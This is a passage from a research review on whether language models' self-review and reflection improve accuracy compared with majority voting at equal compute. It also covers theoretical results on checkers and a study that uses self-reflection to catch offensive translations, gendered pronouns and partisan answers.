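Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought on both sets and in three of the four comparisons on the smaller models. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting therefore usually left accuracy unchanged, either because the model kept its answers or because it introduced as many errors as it fixed. Self-Refine trails voting mostly because voting gained accuracy from the extra tokens. Forced Reflexion never beat a single chain of thought and was usually slightly worse.

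Some of the gap on MATH comes from Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. This hurts methods that produce one final answer more than voting, which can ignore a few unfinished attempts. He repeated the analysis on the 109 MATH questions for which the 7-billion-parameter model gave a readable answer with every method. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points, small enough to be due to chance, and best-of-eight was 2.7 points ahead of voting. Leaving out unfinished answers removes many of the hardest questions, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

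### Picking the best answer and counting the most common

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test because software can count votes among the same eight answers the model chose from, so only the method of selection differs. The last column of the table covers questions where the two methods chose different answers and exactly one was right.

| Model and questions | Model picks | Most common answer | Model right when they differed |
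|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | 33.3% |

The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time, which suggests that it was barely judging the answers. At 7 billion parameters, the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Mirzaei argues that the larger model is still no better than the count at choosing answers and has mostly come to choose the same ones. This is plausible, but the two differed on only 8 GSM8K questions and 24 MATH questions, too few to show whether the model's judgement was improving.

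The original version of Reflexion failed in a different way. The smallest model marked its answers to all 300 questions correct, although it got more than half of the MATH questions wrong, so it never retried. Reflexion then looked accurate for the compute it used because it had become a single chain of thought. Tests of methods that let the model choose when to reflect need to record how often it does.

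### Equal-cost tests on other models

Mirzaei's results may not hold for larger models or for models trained to reason at length. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare voting with a debate in which three copies of the model criticised one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%. The researchers matched the number of responses but not the number of tokens.

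Two studies of newer models reached opposite conclusions. One of them, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), tested reasoning models on the 2025 AIME. Separate attempts did better than successive revisions, especially with Qwen3 models and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. For the revisions, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found.

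*The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested five open models on three sets of questions. With equal computation, successive refinement beat majority voting in 95.6% of configurations, with accuracy gains of up to 46.7%. The paper's 16,000-token limit may be one reason the two results conflict. If separate attempts share a fixed budget, each has less room to finish, while a chain of revisions can build on work already done. *The Sequential Edge* also recommends giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, which could help whether or not the model reviews its work. It is unclear from these two results which method is better for current reasoning models.

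Training may matter more than size. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when models have reliable outside feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it work. Mirzaei notes an earlier finding that a model with about 7 billion parameters beat majority voting after being trained to check answers. His own untrained checker only matched majority voting at that size.

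### What feedback adds to another attempt

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would avoid repeating a mistake after being told that their answer had failed. The models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

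In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four questions. Three language models judged whether each question was clear and simple, had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and differed from existing test questions. The model then explained why its rejected questions had failed and tried to replace them, guided by keywords, an explanation or instructions it had written itself. In a control condition, it just tried again.

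The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, averaged over the four conditions, which means the models fixed about 27% of the invalid questions. As in the early studies of review, only failures went back to the model, so it couldn't spoil a valid question. Trying again without guidance worked about as well as using keywords or instructions. Explanations did somewhat better on average, but the advantage wasn't statistically clear within most models.

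Of the 567 replacements that failed, 85.4% failed for the same kind of reason as the original. Most of these matches would be expected by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Picking each failed replacement's kind of failure at random from the observed mix would still have produced a match 74.7% of the time. Models repeated the original kind of failure only about 11 points more often than that.

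A model can state a rule and still break it. For example, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it wasn't in the test, although it was. After the rejection, the model proposed the same puzzle again with the same justification. The judges could make mistakes too, since their agreement with human labels was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

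Yan and colleagues asked which features of a review matter. They ran five rounds of Self-Refine on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they sampled 20 versions each of the feedback and the revised answer, and kept a typical one of each. They then labelled the text for features such as specificity and "clarity and organization".

Causal discovery tries to separate direct causes from other correlations by searching for the diagram of causes and effects that best fits the data. For example, clear feedback in round 1 might matter only because it leads to specific feedback in round 2. Once the specificity in round 2 is known, the clarity in round 1 gives no further information about the outcome, so the method can drop the direct link between that clarity and the outcome. On MATH questions, the method selected clarity in round 2 and specificity in round 4 as direct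 causes. The evidence was weak because the improvement in fit over a model with no causes was much smaller than the variation between parts of the data. An unmeasured cause could also have distorted the result.

Yan and colleagues therefore ran an intervention on 50 AIME problems, telling the models to emphasise one feature, both or neither. The table gives the number of right answers.

| Emphasis | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Total of 200 |
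|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 19 | 21 | 53 |
| Clarity in round 2 | 1 | 14 | 26 | 23 | 64 |
| Specificity in round 4 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 64 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 51 |

The differences between the four conditions were statistically significant, but they came mostly from the 4-billion-parameter model. Without that model, the totals are 34, 38, 32 and 32. If each feature generally improved answers, the other models should show clearer gains, and combining the two features should have some benefit. The experiment also can't show whether review itself helped, because the models reviewed their work in every condition.

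### When review must help

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved when checking is guaranteed to help in a simple setting. A model solves a problem in n steps, all of which must be right. After each step it checks its work, and if it rejects the step, it tries that step again. Let p be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the share of right steps it rejects, and s the share of wrong steps it accepts. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

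p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s].

This is greater than p exactly when r + s is less than 1. A checker that rejects steps at random has r + s = 1, so with unlimited attempts, any checker better than chance improves accuracy.

Even a poor checker can help a lot over many steps. Suppose p is 90% and a problem has ten steps. Without checking, the model solves 34.9% of problems. If it rejects a fifth of its right steps and accepts half of its wrong ones, each accepted step is right 93.5% of the time, and the model solves 51.1% of problems. Because it retries rejected steps, it needs about 13 attempts per problem instead of 10.

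We can calculate fix and break rates the same way for a review of a whole answer, treated as one step. With the same checker and a starting accuracy of 60%, the fix rate is 35%, the break rate is 6%, and accuracy rises to 70.6%. At a starting accuracy of 95%, the fix rate is 48% and the break rate is only 0.6%. The break rate falls because a model that is usually right will usually replace a rejected right answer with another right one. This is why the theorem has no starting accuracy above which review begins to do harm, although there is one when the fix and break rates are constant.

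Real reviews can break this pattern because a second answer is rarely an independent attempt with the same chance of being right. If a model fails a question once, the question is probably hard for it, so its next attempt is also likely to fail. Yu and colleagues show that allowing for this makes the condition on rejecting right steps stricter. The failed attempt may also influence the new one if the model can still read it, as Cheng and colleagues found when they put wrong solutions in the prompt. The theorem also compares checking with a single attempt, so it doesn't show that checking beats voting with the same amount of compute.

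Yu and colleagues tested the idea on tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking generally improved accuracy unless the model rejected too many correct steps. Learning to check often improved the models' first attempts too, even when they did no checking during testing. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that training much larger models on more reflection mainly improved their first answers.

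RL made the tiny multiplication models more accurate, but it didn't make them better checkers overall. They rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. RL favoured leniency because a false rejection requires an extra attempt, and training limits the number of steps. A similar pressure might help explain why so much reflection in large reasoning models confirms an earlier answer, although nobody has shown this.

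*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) studies a model that keeps its failed attempts in its context. After each failure, reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to take that step again. The paper proves that the benefit depends on whether reflection identifies the earliest wrong step.

Suppose a problem has 20 steps, with one right and one wrong option at each, and the model chooses at random. Each independent attempt has about a one in a million chance of success. If reflection always finds the first wrong step and the model never repeats that mistake, the model corrects one step after each failure and succeeds by its 21st attempt at the latest. If reflection finds only the last wrong step, each failure rules out a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of choices, and an early mistake can go uncorrected for hundreds of thousands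 of attempts.

Wolf and colleagues' general result holds even if reflection finds the first error only some of the time and marks a limited number of correct steps as wrong. The number of attempts needed then grows moderately with the length of the problem, while with separate attempts it can grow exponentially. But the model must not return to a line of reasoning it has already rejected. In their tests on real reasoning models, such loops were a major reason for failure.

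Their theory helps explain when review should work better than voting. Most GSM8K problems are short, and a 7-billion-parameter model gets about 90% of them right in one attempt, so a vote needs few attempts to succeed. Reflection can help most on long problems where a complete attempt almost never succeeds but the first error is easy to find. Finding the first error raises the fix rate, while rejecting right steps raises the break rate or uses up attempts.

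Wolf and colleagues also measured how a small reasoning model's chance of success changed when it corrected itself on the 2025 AIME. They looked only at traces that ended in a right answer. Most corrections made little difference, some lowered the chance of success, and a few raised it a lot. An average over all corrections would therefore be a poor measure of what the best ones achieve.

### Safety and bias

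Review could also improve things other than accuracy on questions with one right answer. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning and three other kinds of task.

Reviewing a finished answer did little to improve reasoning, and the effect depended on the wording of the request. On medical exam questions, one request raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.1% to 63.7% but lowered Gemini's from 55.6% to 43.4%. Another lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 52.5%. Gemini's largest gain was on GSM8K, where review raised its accuracy from 37.3% to 88.1% when it had first answered without showing its working. But asking for a chain of thought at the start gave 93.1%, so the review had mainly given the model a chance to do the working it had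 skipped.

For the safety test, the researchers collected 445 offensive French sentences that all three models had translated, although by the study's standard they should have refused. They added 482 harmless sentences with translations. The bias test used descriptions of people in various professions, half of them with a needless "he" or "she". The third test used partisan and balanced answers to political questions. The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini distinguished faulty answers from sound ones with the best request for each test.

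| Fault | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Translating offensive text | 75.8% | 2.2% |
| Needless gendered pronoun | 77.0% | 5.7% |
| Partisan answer | 100% | 12.3% |

If flagging an answer leads the model to withhold or correct it, these are fix and break rates, and the gap between them is much larger than in most of the reasoning experiments. The other models did less well. Gemini caught only 36.3% of the offensive translations and 44.2% of the gendered descriptions, though it flagged few sound answers. Llama did barely better than chance on either task.

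About half of the answers in these tests were faulty, which makes review look more useful than it would be in practice. At the rates in the table, review would block more harmless translations than offensive ones if fewer than about 3% of translations were offensive. For partisan answers, the threshold is about 11%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt their requests to get past the review.

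In a control experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to watch for unsafe content but showed it only the French sentence, not its own translation. It caught about as many offensive sentences as before, but let through only 82.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 97.8% when it saw both texts. Asking the model to watch for unsafe content was therefore enough to catch offensive text, and seeing the translation mainly prevented false alarms. Gemini did better without the translation, so not every model benefits from seeing it.

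Liu and colleagues suggest that review helps most when a model has two goals at once. A model translating a sentence may overlook whether it should translate it at all, and a separate review lets it consider that question alone. In such cases the model already has the ability it needs. But a model that makes an algebra mistake because it doesn't understand the method will probably accept the mistake when it reviews the proof.

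Some faults are also easier to see than others. An offensive word or a needless pronoun is visible in the answer, but a proof can read well and still depend on one false step, which the model may find only by redoing the work. Similarly, going back to earlier steps helped the tiny models that Yu and colleagues trained with Sudoku, where a repeated number in a row reveals a mistake, but not with multiplication, where finding an error means recalculating the earlier steps. Rules outside mathematics can be hard to check too. Weatherhead and colleagues' models had to compare their own question with others from memory to avoid copying an existing test question, and they often failed.
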